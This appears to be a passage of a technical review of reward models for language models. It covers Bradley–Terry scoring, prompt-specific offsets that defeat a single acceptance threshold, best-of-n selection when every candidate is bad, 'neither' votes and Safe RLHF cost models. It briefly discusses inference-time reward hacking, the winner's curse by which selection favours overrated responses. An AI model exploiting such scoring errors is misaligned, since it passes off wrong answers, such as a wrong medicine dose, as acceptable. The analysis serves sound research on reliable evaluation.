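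However, the learned order depends on which responses are compared. If A is compared only with B and wins 73.1% of the time, its score is log(0.731/0.269), or 1. If C is compared only with D and wins just as often, C also scores 1 and D scores −1. D, the right dose, then scores two points below A, the wrong one. Adding an equal number of comparisons between D and A, which D almost always wins, lowers A's overall win rate to 36.7% and its score to −0.55, and raises D's score to 0.55. The same paper also argues for comparing responses to different prompts, which would help here by comparing bad answers with stronger ones.

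Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, the classifier loss raises the scores of bad responses that win their comparisons, even if the reward model already scores every response correctly. The table shows how one step of size 1 would change four free scores that start at their true values, given the labels "A over B" and "C over D".

| Loss | A (−3) | B (−4) | C (4) | D (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | +0.27 | −0.27 | +0.27 | −0.27 |
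| Bradley–Terry with centring penalty, λ = 0.01 | +0.41 | −0.13 | +0.13 | −0.41 |
| Classifier | +0.95 | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.95 |
| Bradley–Terry plus classifier | +1.22 | −0.29 | +0.29 | −1.22 |

Under Bradley–Terry, B's low score is enough to explain A's win. The classifier's prediction depends only on A's score. At a score of −3, it gives A a 4.7% chance of winning, so when A wins, training raises A's score by a large step. It lowers the score of D, which gave the correct dose but lost to a better answer, by an equally large step.

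The last row is a loss that Hong and colleagues took from earlier work and tested as a deliberately extreme case. They expected it to generalise worse than the plain loss because it widens the gaps further. They were concerned about overfitting, not bad pairs, but the table shows that this loss also has the classifier's problem.

Something similar can happen without a reward model. KTO, a method that Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a language model directly on responses marked as desirable or undesirable. A person judging each response on its own merits would correctly mark A as undesirable. But if a developer converts old preference pairs by marking winners as desirable and losers as undesirable, A is marked as desirable and the model is trained to imitate it.

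The damage from such a conversion depends on the dataset. In PKU-SafeRLHF, where Kumar and colleagues found that most preferred responses were unsafe, it would mark many unsafe responses as desirable. In HH-RLHF, where they found that most rejected responses were safe, the main error would be marking safe responses as undesirable.

### What trained reward models show

The numbers in the painkiller example are exact, but they come from four hand-made features that training never changes, whereas in practice the representations change a great deal. Hong and colleagues derive the gradient for the representations and find the same symmetry as with free scores, where each step pushes the winner's representation along u and the loser's the opposite way by the same amount. In reward models built on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, they found that the distance between the two representations grew throughout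 training, while the length of u stayed close to its starting value of 1. Most of the growth in the score gaps therefore came from the network moving the representations apart. A network that changes in this way could learn to represent either the dose or the advice more sharply.

Measured scores tend to be positive for preferred responses and negative for rejected ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) plots scores during training with a loss for graded preferences, which is related to the Bradley–Terry loss. Without a penalty on large values, the scores of both groups kept moving further from zero. With a penalty, scores on held-out data settled at roughly 0 to 2 for preferred responses and −1 to −2 for rejected ones.

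Such curves average over all the winners, good and bad, so they don't prove that bad winners get positive scores. In the painkiller example, the true scores of the two winners are −3 and 4, which average 0.5, and those of the two losers are −4 and 3, which average −0.5. A reward model that had inflated A and deflated D, with both winners at 0.5 and both losers at −0.5, would have the same averages. Distinguishing the two cases requires judging separately whether each response is acceptable, then plotting one curve for the winners of both-bad pairs and another for the losers of both-good pairs.

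## Can one score threshold serve every prompt?

A developer who accepts every response that scores above 0.5 assumes that 0.5 means the same quality on every prompt. Bradley–Terry training does not guarantee this, because adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. These offsets don't affect best-of-n, which compares only responses to the same prompt. They also cancel when a developer compares two language models' average scores on the same prompts, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise*.

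Filtering training data written by a language model can involve comparing scores across prompts. Lambert works through a small case with five prompts and four responses to each. Keeping the best response to each prompt selects responses with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the best five of all twenty selects two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best response scores 0.6. This second method ranks responses across prompts, which here amounts to a threshold of 0.7. If we add 0.2 to every score for the fifth prompt, its best response is selected, even though the response hasn't changed.

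A developer may also want to stop sampling once a response is good enough, instead of drawing a fixed number every time. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal for a deployed system as a single threshold that filters out unacceptable responses for any prompt.

### A threshold that fails in both directions

Suppose a reward model has learned every score gap correctly, but with an offset of +2 on the fever question and −1 on the question about train times. A barely acceptable response has a true quality of 0, so it scores 2 on the fever question and −1 on the train question. The developer knows neither offset and sets the threshold at 0.5.

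| Prompt | Response | True quality | Score | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | Right dose (D) | 3 | 5 | Returned |
| Fever | Dose slightly too high | −1 | 1 | Returned: false acceptance |
| Fever | Dose three times too high, with advice (A) | −3 | −1 | Rejected |
| Trains | Right time and platform | 2 | 1 | Returned |
| Trains | Right time, no platform | 1 | 0 | Rejected, though acceptable |
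| Trains | Last year's timetable | −2 | −3 | Rejected |

With an offset of c, a response passes when its true quality exceeds 0.5 − c, which is −1.5 for the fever question and 1.5 for the question about trains. Moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. With a threshold of 2, no unacceptable fever answer passes, but an answer about trains needs a true quality above 3. With a threshold of −1, the system returns every acceptable answer about trains, but also every fever answer better than A.

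A ranking test would miss these errors, because the responses to each prompt are in the right order.

### Different score levels on different prompts

Two studies of real reward models found that the same score can correspond to different ranks among the responses to different prompts. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons of helpful answers. They then picked ten test prompts at random, scored 100 responses to each and plotted the scores against the responses' ranks. They define a reward model as perfectly calibrated if each response's score equals its rank, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1. On most of the ten prompts, the scores clearly differed from the ranks, by an amount that varied from prompt to prompt.

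In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) scored 960 responses to each of 100 prompts and found that the median score varied widely between prompts. They concluded that a fixed threshold is inadequate.

That conclusion does not follow from the medians alone. Suppose a language model nearly always gets train times right and nearly always gets the dose wrong. Even a perfect reward model with no arbitrary offsets would give the two prompts very different medians, and a response scoring 0.5 would rank near the bottom for the train prompt and near the top for the dose prompt. A single threshold would still work, passing most of the train answers and almost none of the dose answers. Neither study had people judge whether the responses were good, so neither can distinguish this case from an arbitrary offset.

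### Testing the scores against absolute ratings

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did have such judgements, from two datasets, HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, in which people rated the helpfulness of single responses from 0 to 4. They first measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2 the share was 34% to 64% for six reward models and about zero for the human ratings. On HelpSteer it was 45% to 65% for eighteen models that score responses and 26% for the human ratings.

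Taken at face value, these figures mean that most of the difference in level between prompts is not a difference in quality, but the human share may be too low for two reasons. First, HelpSteer had only one rater per response, and a rater's random errors make responses to the same prompt look more different than they are. Correcting for this raises the human share from 26% to between 32% and 55%, depending on the assumed reliability of the raters, which could close much of the gap. Second, HelpSteer2's raters judged the responses to a prompt one after another and may have graded them partly against each other, which would hide real differences between prompts.

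A second experiment tested whether the levels carry useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled 1,512 HelpSteer responses to 378 prompts and kept the 30% that each of the six reward models scored highest. The selected sets had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible one. For each prompt, they then generated twelve more responses, averaged their scores and subtracted that average from each candidate's score. This leaves the order within each prompt unchanged but removes most of the difference in level between prompts.

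Removing those differences by subtraction lowered the average rating for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The selection then included more responses from prompts with poor candidates and fewer from prompts with good ones. If the differences had been pure noise, removing them should have improved the selection.

The same thing happened on IFEval, where subtracting the average lowered the pass rate of the selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points. IFEval has 541 prompts, and a program checks whether each response followed the instructions. This test is closer to a judgement of acceptable or unacceptable, and all six candidates failed on 54 of the prompts.

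The levels carry some information even though three of the six models learned only from comparisons. This is probably because what a reward model learns from other prompts sets the levels that the labels leave undetermined, and those levels are often roughly right.

A third experiment suggests roughly how much is missing. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained the same small language model on the same HelpSteer2 pairs twice, once with the Bradley–Terry loss and once with a loss that fits the human ratings directly. When each reward model picked the best of four responses to a prompt, the average ratings of their picks differed by only 0.016 points, which could easily be chance. When each picked the top 30% of responses across prompts, the average rating was 3.04 for the Bradley–Terry model and 3.22 for the model fitted to ratings. The Bradley–Terry model's gain over random selection was a little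 over half the other model's.

These results don't test a fixed threshold directly, because the cut-off for the top 30% changes with the data. So the researchers also took the score that kept 30% of responses on one half of the HelpSteer prompts and used it as a fixed threshold on other data. On the other half of HelpSteer, it kept 26% to 35% of responses. On HelpSteer2, it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models.

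This may be a failure of the threshold, but as with the medians, more responses may have passed on HelpSteer2 because more were good. Those that passed had average ratings of 3.19 to 3.39, almost the same as on the original prompts. More worryingly, responses rated below 2 made up 3.4% to 8.5% of those that passed on HelpSteer2, up from 0.4% to 3.1% on the original prompts. If a rating below 2 counts as unacceptable, false acceptances became more common with every model, and many times more common with some.

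Peng and colleagues tested the same property with labels from real conversations. They used a language model to classify each user's next message as a positive or negative reaction to the response, which gave 948 labelled responses to different requests. They then measured the probability that a reward model scores a randomly chosen response with a positive reaction above a randomly chosen one with a negative reaction. Reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss did clearly worse than WildReward, which was trained on absolute satisfaction labels.

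WildReward had an advantage in this test because its training labels came from the same collection of conversations and were produced in much the same way. On HelpSteer, where it had no such advantage, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the responses it selected had an average rating of 3.24. Of the other six models, the three trained on comparisons reached 3.20 to 3.27 and the three trained on ratings reached 3.28 to 3.33, but two of the last three had HelpSteer ratings in their training data.

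On this evidence, a single threshold on Bradley–Terry scores does far better than chance, but the offsets between prompts make it less accurate. The average ratings are also a poor guide to the worst prompts, because a threshold can do well over hundreds of prompts and still pass every wrong dose on one of them.

### Replacing scores with ranks

One fix is to compare a response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt, rather than use its absolute level. Balashankar and colleagues replace each score with the probability that the response outscores a newly sampled response from the language model, counting a tie as half a win. They estimate this probability by sampling 100 responses to the prompt and counting how many the original response outscores. With 95% probability, the estimates for all possible responses to that prompt are simultaneously within about 0.14 of their true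 values.

Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt does not change which response beats which, so it does not affect the new scores. Neither does stretching the scale, as long as the order stays the same. The researchers also prove that, if ties are negligible, the new scores of the language model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt.

Because of that last property, one threshold can't work for every prompt. A threshold of 0.9 accepts one response in ten on every prompt. If the language model always gets the dose wrong, every accepted response is a false acceptance, and if it always gets the train time right, the system rejects nine good answers in ten. When each prompt has ten equally likely answers, the best of ten wrong doses and the best of ten excellent answers both score 0.95.

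The ranks still suit their intended use. Balashankar and colleagues use them as rewards in reinforcement learning to make the better responses to each prompt more likely, and a version adapted to best-of-n improved win rates by up to 3% to 8%. But a rank of 0.95 does not show that a response is good.

Kalayci and colleagues use percentiles to decide when to stop sampling. Their benchmark, κ, is the score at the 99th percentile of the language model's responses to the prompt. A response with score v then has an "acceptance rate" of

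min(2σ(v − κ), 1)

A response at the benchmark or above gets 1, and one that scores a point below it gets 0.54. The formula uses only the difference between v and κ, so the offset cancels. The result still depends on how widely the scores are spread. If training had doubled every score gap, the second response would be two points below the benchmark and get 0.24.

The 99th percentile is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it while sampling. After a minimum number of responses, it fits a curve to the scores above the median and uses the curve to estimate the percentile and the likely gain from another response. It stops when that gain is too small to justify generating one. In a simpler version, the developer chooses a target acceptance rate and the algorithm stops when the best response so far reaches it. With a target of 0.9, it stops once the best score is within about 0.2 points of the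 estimated 99th percentile.

With 200 prompts, four language models and two reward models, the simpler version of the method needed 15% to 35% fewer responses than best-of-n to reach the same average acceptance rate, for targets of 0.75 and above. The acceptance rate comes from the same reward scores, however, so the experiment shows that the method finds high-ranking responses with less computation, but not whether those responses are good.

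Kalayci and colleagues say the acceptance rate approximates the chance that a user accepts the response. This holds only if a response at the 99th percentile is acceptable. If the language model gives only wrong doses and A sits at the 99th percentile, A has an acceptance rate of 1. The algorithm has no counterpart to the outside option, so it stops and returns A to the parent.

Percentiles also discard useful information in a prompt's score level. If every response to a prompt scores −5, the language model may well be unable to answer it. Quality dropped when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted the prompt averages, which suggests that such a low level is often informative. They also tried subtracting only a fraction of the average, choosing the fraction that worked best on one half of the prompts. The best fraction was nearly always zero. The centring penalty sets the level during training,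 but it too pulls good and bad pairs towards the same level.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

The other repair keeps the scores and adds comparisons between responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* points out that the Bradley–Terry formula does not require both responses to answer the same prompt. If response y₁ answers prompt x₁ and response y₂ answers prompt x₂, the offsets C(x₁) and C(x₂) no longer cancel. They change the score gap by C(x₁) − C(x₂), which changes the loss.

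In the threshold example, the slightly high dose scores 1 and the right train time without a platform scores 0, so the reward model predicts that labellers prefer the dose 73% of the time. The true qualities of these responses are −1 and 1, so labellers who judged on that scale would prefer the dose only 12% of the time. Training on their labels would lower the fever scores relative to the train scores until the difference of 3 between the two offsets disappeared.

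If the responses to each of 1,000 prompts already form one connected group, the data leave 1,000 additive constants undetermined, one per prompt. Each comparison between two groups that are not yet connected removes one constant, so 999 such comparisons would leave a single constant for the whole scale. A developer would want many more, because a single label provides little information about the size of the difference between two scores.

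That last constant determines where the threshold should be. Once the offsets agree, acceptable answers begin at the same score for the fever question and the train question, but that score could be 2, −1 or 50. As with a single prompt, more comparisons can't determine which. When a labeller prefers last year's timetable to a triple dose, the comparison helps align the two prompts' scores but doesn't show that both answers are unacceptable.

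The experiments in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* support comparisons between prompts, but for a different reason. The researchers used existing reward models to simulate labellers, adding random errors that were more common when two responses had similar scores. They trained new reward models on 40,000 comparisons, either between responses to the same prompt or between responses to different prompts, and used each model to pick the best of 500 responses. The models trained on comparisons between prompts picked responses that scored higher under the reward model that had supplied the labels.

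The proposed explanation is that responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than responses to the same prompt, so labellers make fewer mistakes when comparing them. If labellers behave as the Bradley–Terry model assumes and response quality follows a bell curve, they label about 67% of random pairs correctly when the standard deviation of quality is 1, and 78% when it is 2. Two further experiments fit this explanation. When the researchers built same-prompt pairs from the two middle-ranked of ten responses, the reward models were often useless, and comparisons between prompts helped a great deal. When they used the best and worst of the ten, the advantage of comparing between prompts mostly disappeared.

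Offsets don't affect best-of-n, however, so these results are not evidence that the new reward models were better suited to a threshold. Another problem is that the simulated labellers judged responses to different prompts by comparing scores from an existing reward model. If that model had arbitrary offsets, the new models would have learned them too.

Human labellers would not have that problem, but it isn't obvious what it means for an answer about a child's fever to be better than an answer about trains. Some labellers might judge how well each answer responds to its own prompt, which is the judgement a threshold requires. Others might prefer the fever answer because the subject matters more, and their labels would produce a new offset that favours important topics.

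### How much both-bad pairs add

A pair of two excellent answers or a linking comparison leaves the offset just as undetermined as a both-bad pair does. Both-bad pairs are therefore not the cause of the offset, and a dataset without them would still not determine where the threshold belongs.

In the safety data for Llama 2, 35 of every 100 pairs had two unsafe responses, 47 had two safe ones, and 18 were linking comparisons, with one of each. Suppose, as a worst case, that every response has its own score, all scores start at zero, and training treats every pair alike. Each winner then ends above zero and each loser equally far below, so a threshold of zero accepts every winner and rejects every loser. The system would accept an unsafe response in each of the 35 pairs, reject a safe one in each of the 47, and sort both responses correctly only in the 18. Pairs of two safe responses would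 therefore cause more errors than pairs of two unsafe ones.

A real reward model does better because what it learns from linking comparisons carries over to other prompts. If the labelling budget is fixed, both-bad pairs can do indirect harm by taking the place of linking comparisons, and so can pairs of two good responses. None of the experiments above varied the share of either kind of pair, so the size of this effect is unknown.

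The two kinds of pair do differ in the harm a wrong offset causes. If the offset is too high on a prompt that the language model answers well, the system still returns good answers and nobody notices. On a prompt that the language model nearly always gets wrong, the same error makes the system return wrong answers as acceptable ones. These prompts also produce most both-bad pairs, so their training data will often contain few or no linking comparisons to bring the scores down.

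## What does best-of-n return when every candidate is bad?

Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring candidate without applying a threshold. Adding the same constant to every candidate's score doesn't change which one is highest, so the +2 offset on the fever question, which let a slightly high dose past the threshold, has no effect here. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a score equal to true quality plus a constant is numerically wrong but ranks responses perfectly, so taking more samples can't make the selected responses worse on average. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-n depends only on the ranks of the scores, so stretching the gaps between scores doesn't change the selection either.

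If the language model writes four wrong doses for the fever question and four good answers about train times, best-of-4 returns a wrong dose to the parent and a good answer to the traveller. Because each prompt's scores have an unknown offset, the developer can't tell from the scores which of the two answers is acceptable.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) distinguishes ranking, which picks the best of several candidates, from verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate on its own. Best-of-n with a Bradley–Terry reward model only ranks the candidates.

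### How often every candidate is bad

If 5% of a language model's responses to a prompt are acceptable and the samples are independent, all n candidates are bad with probability 0.95^n, which is 81% for n = 4, 44% for n = 16 and 19% for n = 32. When they are all bad, even a perfect ranker returns a bad response. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) states the general limit that a method that only selects can't return a correct response more often than the candidates include one. This holds whether or not the samples are independent.

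By the same formula, 100 samples would reduce the probability that every candidate is bad to 0.6%. But the formula underestimates this probability if 5% is an average over prompts of unequal difficulty. Suppose the model gets 10% of its responses right on half the prompts and none on the other half. The average is still 5%, but with n = 32 every candidate is bad on 52% of prompts, and more sampling cannot bring that below 50%.

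Real models' wrong answers cluster on certain problems, so every candidate is wrong more often than average accuracy suggests. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, averaged 27% accuracy on 128 competition mathematics problems. If the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a set of 512 school mathematics questions with 32 answers each, where 20.9% of the answers were correct. If the questions were equally hard, fewer than one in a thousand would have had 32 wrong answers, but about 23% did.

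### Letting the labeller choose "neither"

The system can detect that every candidate has failed only if its scores have a zero point. Safety labels could provide one. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, use an outside option. They show the labeller two responses and a "neither" choice, and train the reward model on whichever of the three the labeller picks.

Their model comes from the economist Daniel McFadden's work on how people choose among several options. Each option has a score, random noise is added to it, and the labeller picks the option with the highest total. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which gives simple formulas for the probabilities. Rho and Lee fix the score of "neither" at zero, so for answers A and B

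P(A) = e^(r_A) / (1 + e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

P(neither) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

where the 1 is e^0, the term for "neither". Dividing the first line by the second and taking the logarithm gives

r_A = log(P(A) / P(neither))

A's score r_A is thus the log-odds of choosing A over "neither". A labeller who sees only A accepts it with probability σ(r_A), which is 50% at a score of 0 and 4.7% at −3. Among labellers who pick one of the two answers, a fraction σ(r_A − r_B) choose A, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

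The offset now affects the predictions. If A scores −3 and B scores −4, the model predicts that labellers will reject both 94% of the time. Raising the scores to 0.5 and −0.5 keeps the gap the same but lowers that prediction to 31%, so the share of "neither" votes indicates which level is right. A score of zero represents the standard labellers apply to that prompt. Rho and Lee expect this standard to be stricter for a factual question than for creative writing.

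The loss is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the labeller's choice. Its gradient with respect to the score of response i is P(i) − 1 if the labeller chose i and P(i) otherwise. The table shows how one gradient step of size 1 changes two free scores that both start at zero.

| Label | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
| "A over B", forced choice | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| "A", with "neither" available | +0.67 | −0.33 |
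| "Neither" | −0.33 | −0.33 |

A "neither" vote lowers both scores, whereas a forced choice between the same two bad answers raises one of them.

However, a "neither" vote doesn't record which response was less bad. If labellers behave as the formula assumes, 1,000 votes on A and B contain about 936 for "neither", 47 for A and 17 for B. Only 64 votes carry information about the order, compared with all 1,000 under a forced choice. This loss matters if the system must return something even when every candidate is bad, because it then has to pick the least harmful one. It matters much less if the system can decline to answer.

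The zero point also depends on keeping the votes in their natural proportions. Rho and Lee warn against rebalancing the data when "neither" is much more or less common than the other choices. Discarding half the "neither" votes at random would double the odds of every response against "neither" and so raise every score by log 2, or 0.69. Responses with true scores between −0.69 and 0 would then appear acceptable.

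The formula is also known to behave oddly when responses are nearly identical, because it treats the noise on each one as independent. If a labeller chose between twenty copies of answer A, each with a score of −3, and one option with a score of 0, the formula would give about a 50% chance of picking a copy of A. Rho and Lee consider the assumption tolerable for their setting, and the distortion is much smaller with two responses per vote.

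### An experiment with film reviews

Rho and Lee tested their method with Gemma 3 270M, a Google language model with only 270 million parameters. They trained it to write positive film reviews, then gave it the openings of negative ones to continue. A separate sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 (certainly negative) to 1 (certainly positive). They treated this score as the continuation's true quality and counted anything above 0 as acceptable.

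Rho and Lee used a simulated labeller instead of people. For each vote, they added Gumbel noise to the true qualities of two continuations and to the zero for "neither", then recorded the option with the highest total. They trained a reward model, also built on Gemma, on 10,000 of these votes. The noise was large relative to the narrow range of quality, so even when both continuations were as negative as possible, the simulated labeller would choose one of them over "neither" 42% of the time.

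On a test set that Rho and Lee describe as 1,000 prompts, false acceptances rose from 104 at n = 1 to 210 at n = 32, although the average true quality of the selected responses also rose.

Rho and Lee attribute this problem to reward models trained on pairwise comparisons, but their failing baseline appears to use the same outside-option reward model as their proposed method. They count a false acceptance when the reward model scores a response above zero and its true quality is below zero, a test that means little for Bradley–Terry scores. They also describe training only one reward model. The rise to 210 therefore seems to have happened with a reward model that already had a zero point.

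A reward model scores some responses too high and others too low. Best-of-n picks the response with the highest score, so it favours those the model has overrated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores 2% of bad responses above zero, with independent errors. If all n candidates are bad, the chance that at least one scores above zero is 1 − 0.98^n. If 5% of responses are acceptable and always outscore the bad ones, a bad response is accepted only when all n candidates are bad and at least one scores above zero, which has probability 0.95^n × (1 − 0.98^n).

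| n | False acceptance, no acceptable responses | False acceptance, 5% acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 16 | 27.6% | 12.2% |
| 32 | 47.6% | 9.2% |
| 64 | 72.6% | 2.7% |

If the language model can occasionally produce a good answer, drawing more samples first increases false acceptances and later reduces them, but if it never can, false acceptances only increase. Rho and Lee argue mathematically for the rise on hard prompts, where acceptable responses are very rare, as long as n is not too large.

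### Why the threshold must rise with n

A threshold of zero gets easier to pass with every extra sample, because only the highest score has to pass. Rho and Lee correct for this by raising the threshold. Let F(t) be the share of responses to hard prompts that score t or less. The highest of n independent scores is then at most t with probability F(t)^n. They choose the threshold τ_n so that

F(τ_n)^n = F(0)

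which means that the best of n responses passes τ_n only as often as a single response passes zero. If 2% of single responses pass zero, the threshold for n = 32 is the score that only 0.063% of them exceed, since 1 − 0.98^(1/32) is 0.00063. Rho and Lee never let the threshold fall below zero, unlike percentile-based stopping, which can accept the best of any set of bad answers.

In the experiment, the thresholds were 0.260 for n = 4, 0.380 for n = 8, 0.599 for n = 16 and 0.748 for n = 32. The system generated 16 responses and stopped if the best scored above 0.599. Otherwise it generated another 16 and compared the best of all 32 with 0.748. If that response also fell short, the system could return it anyway or decline to answer.

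| Method | Acceptable, passed | Unacceptable, passed | Unacceptable, rejected | Acceptable, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32, threshold 0 | 1,539 | 210 | 177 | 74 |
| Two batches of 16, threshold 0 | 1,510 | 225 | 192 | 73 |
| Two batches of 16, rising threshold | 1,053 | 63 | 336 | 548 |

The counts for each method add up to 2,000, not 1,000, and Rho and Lee don't explain why, so comparisons between the rows are safer than error rates per prompt. In the first row, the zero point caught 177 of the 387 unacceptable winners. The rising threshold cut false acceptances from 210 to 63, or by 70%. Batches with a threshold of zero brought no improvement, so the reduction came from the higher threshold.

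The improvement also meant rejecting more acceptable responses, 548 instead of 74. In total, 1,116 responses passed instead of 1,749. The unacceptable share of those fell by about half, from 12.0% to 5.6%, so part of the 70% reduction in unacceptable responses that passed came from passing fewer responses overall. Average true quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466, which Rho and Lee call negligible. But that average probably includes the responses that failed the threshold, in which case it doesn't measure the loss to a user who gets no answer.

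Checking after every batch also weakens the guarantee somewhat, because a bad response gets several chances to pass. With two equal batches, the probability that nothing passes is F(0)^1.5 instead of F(0). If 2% of single responses score above zero, the overall pass rate is 3.0% with two batches and 5.3% with eight.

A more serious weakness is that the thresholds come entirely from the reward model's own scores. Rho and Lee generated 150 responses to each of 500 prompts and used a statistical test to find hard prompts, those on which fewer than 5% of responses would score above zero. At the significance level they chose, a prompt qualifies only if at most one of its 150 responses scores above zero. If the reward model wrongly scores many bad responses to a prompt above zero, that prompt doesn't count as hard, so the worst errors in scoring don't affect the thresholds.

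The highest threshold also depends on very few scores. At most one hard-prompt score in 150 is above zero, so at most about 2 in 10,000 can be above the threshold for n = 32. If 100 of the 500 prompts were hard, that would be at most about three scores out of 15,000.

### How far the result carries

The simulated labellers followed the formula that the reward model assumes, and every prompt had the same standard of acceptability. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether real people choose this way, or whether the reward model can learn standards that differ between prompts. It also had no Bradley–Terry reward model for comparison, so it doesn't measure how much the "neither" votes improved on forced choices. The doubling of false acceptances is specific to this small model and its noisy labels. The general effect should hold much more widely, because each extra sample gives scoring errors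 another chance to pass a fixed threshold.

Iyengar found that stricter acceptance thresholds work better with larger n. The data consist of 22 attempts by a coding agent at each of 492 issues in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of bugs and feature requests from real software projects. A language model estimated the probability that each attempt was correct. With one attempt per issue, rejecting attempts rated below 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the system had no other attempt to use when it rejected a correct one. Iyengar's planning method used no threshold for n = 1, a lenient one for n = 2 and a stricter one for n = 4 and above.

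A formula from the same work shows why. Suppose 5% of responses are correct and the system returns a random one of those that pass a check. A lenient check passes 90% of correct responses and 2% of wrong ones, while a strict check passes 50% and 0.2%. With n = 4, the system returns a correct response 16% of the time under the lenient check and 10% under the strict one. With n = 100, the figures are 70% and 87%. The lenient figure cannot exceed 70%, however many samples the system draws, because about 30% of the responses that pass are wrong.

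Iyengar counts declining to answer as a failure, no better than a wrong response. But for the parent with a feverish child, declining is much better than giving a wrong dose, so a developer would want a strict threshold even for n = 1.

Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 candidates per prompt and answers that a program could check. Average correctness rarely fell as n grew, and only on code generation tasks. This does not rule out an increase in false acceptances, which doubled in Rho and Lee's experiment even as average correctness rose. On a prompt with no correct candidates, correctness is zero for every n, so this measure cannot show whether a wrong answer has become more likely to pass a threshold.

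A threshold that works well for one language model may not work for another. Iyengar compared the wrong answers that two language models, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, gave to mathematics problems. With 16 of 19 reward models, the larger model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each language model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the difference disappeared. A developer who moves to a stronger language model therefore needs to recalibrate the threshold, even if the reward model stays the same.

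## Which extra labels let a score mean "acceptable"?

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt never fix a zero point that separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones, so a developer who wants one needs another kind of label. One way is to add an outside option that lets labellers choose "neither", but that vote doesn't record which response was less bad. If labellers compare the two responses and also judge whether each one is acceptable, the data contain both their order and their acceptability.

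### A comparison with an imagined response

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected both kinds of label. Crowdworkers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on the helpfulness rankings, and a "cost model" on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model gives higher scores to more harmful responses, so the "winner" of a harmlessness pair is the more harmful response.

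If the winner has cost c_w and the loser has cost c_l, the loss is

loss = −log σ(c_w − c_l) − log σ(s_w c_w) − log σ(s_l c_l)

where s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The part with c_w − c_l is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Each of the other two parts is a sign term, which shrinks as a response's cost moves further onto the correct side of zero.

Dai and colleagues interpret a sign term as a Bradley–Terry comparison between the response and an imagined one exactly on the boundary, with a cost of zero. The model gives probability σ(c) to a harmful response being ranked as more harmful than the imagined one, and σ(−c) to a harmless response being ranked as less harmful. Nobody has to write the imagined response. Comparing every labelled response to a prompt with it links them all into one group, and its fixed cost of zero removes the group's free constant. Adding 10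 to every cost for a prompt would now greatly increase the loss on its harmless responses.

In the earlier example of two answers with wrong doses, the cost model might currently assign a cost of 0.2 to answer B, which leaves out the advice to see a doctor, and −0.5 to answer A, which includes it. The order is right, but A's negative cost wrongly classes it as harmless. The table shows how one training step of size 1 changes the two costs if they can move freely.

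| Part of the loss | Change in A (−0.5) | Change in B (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison: B is more harmful | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| Sign terms: both are harmful | +0.62 | +0.45 |
| Total | +0.29 | +0.78 |

The comparison alone would move A's score further into the harmless range. The safety label has a stronger effect, so A's score moves towards "harmful" instead, but the gap between the two answers' scores still grows from 0.7 to 1.19.

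The two pushes on A balance when A's cost is half of B's. Both parts of the loss keep raising B's cost, so A's cost rises too, and after enough steps both are above zero. For two harmless responses, the directions are reversed and both costs end up below zero.

The sign terms also make the cost interpretable. If a fraction f of labellers call a response harmful, the sign terms alone are minimized when its cost is log(f / (1 − f)). A cost of zero therefore means that labellers split evenly, which is a lax standard for a response about a child's medicine. A developer willing to accept at most one in ten labellers calling a response harmful would set the threshold at about −2.2.

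### How well the cost model worked

Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each of three rounds. The models ranked 74% to 76% of test pairs correctly by harmfulness. They put 95.6% of responses on the correct side of zero in the first round, but only 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two. From the second round, researchers added prompts they had written to draw out harmful responses, and these harder prompts probably explain the fall. A further model, trained on balanced data from all three rounds, ranked 70.4% of pairs correctly and classified 85.8% of responses correctly. The accuracy figures combine false acceptances with false alarms, so they don't show how many harmful responses the models classified as harmless.

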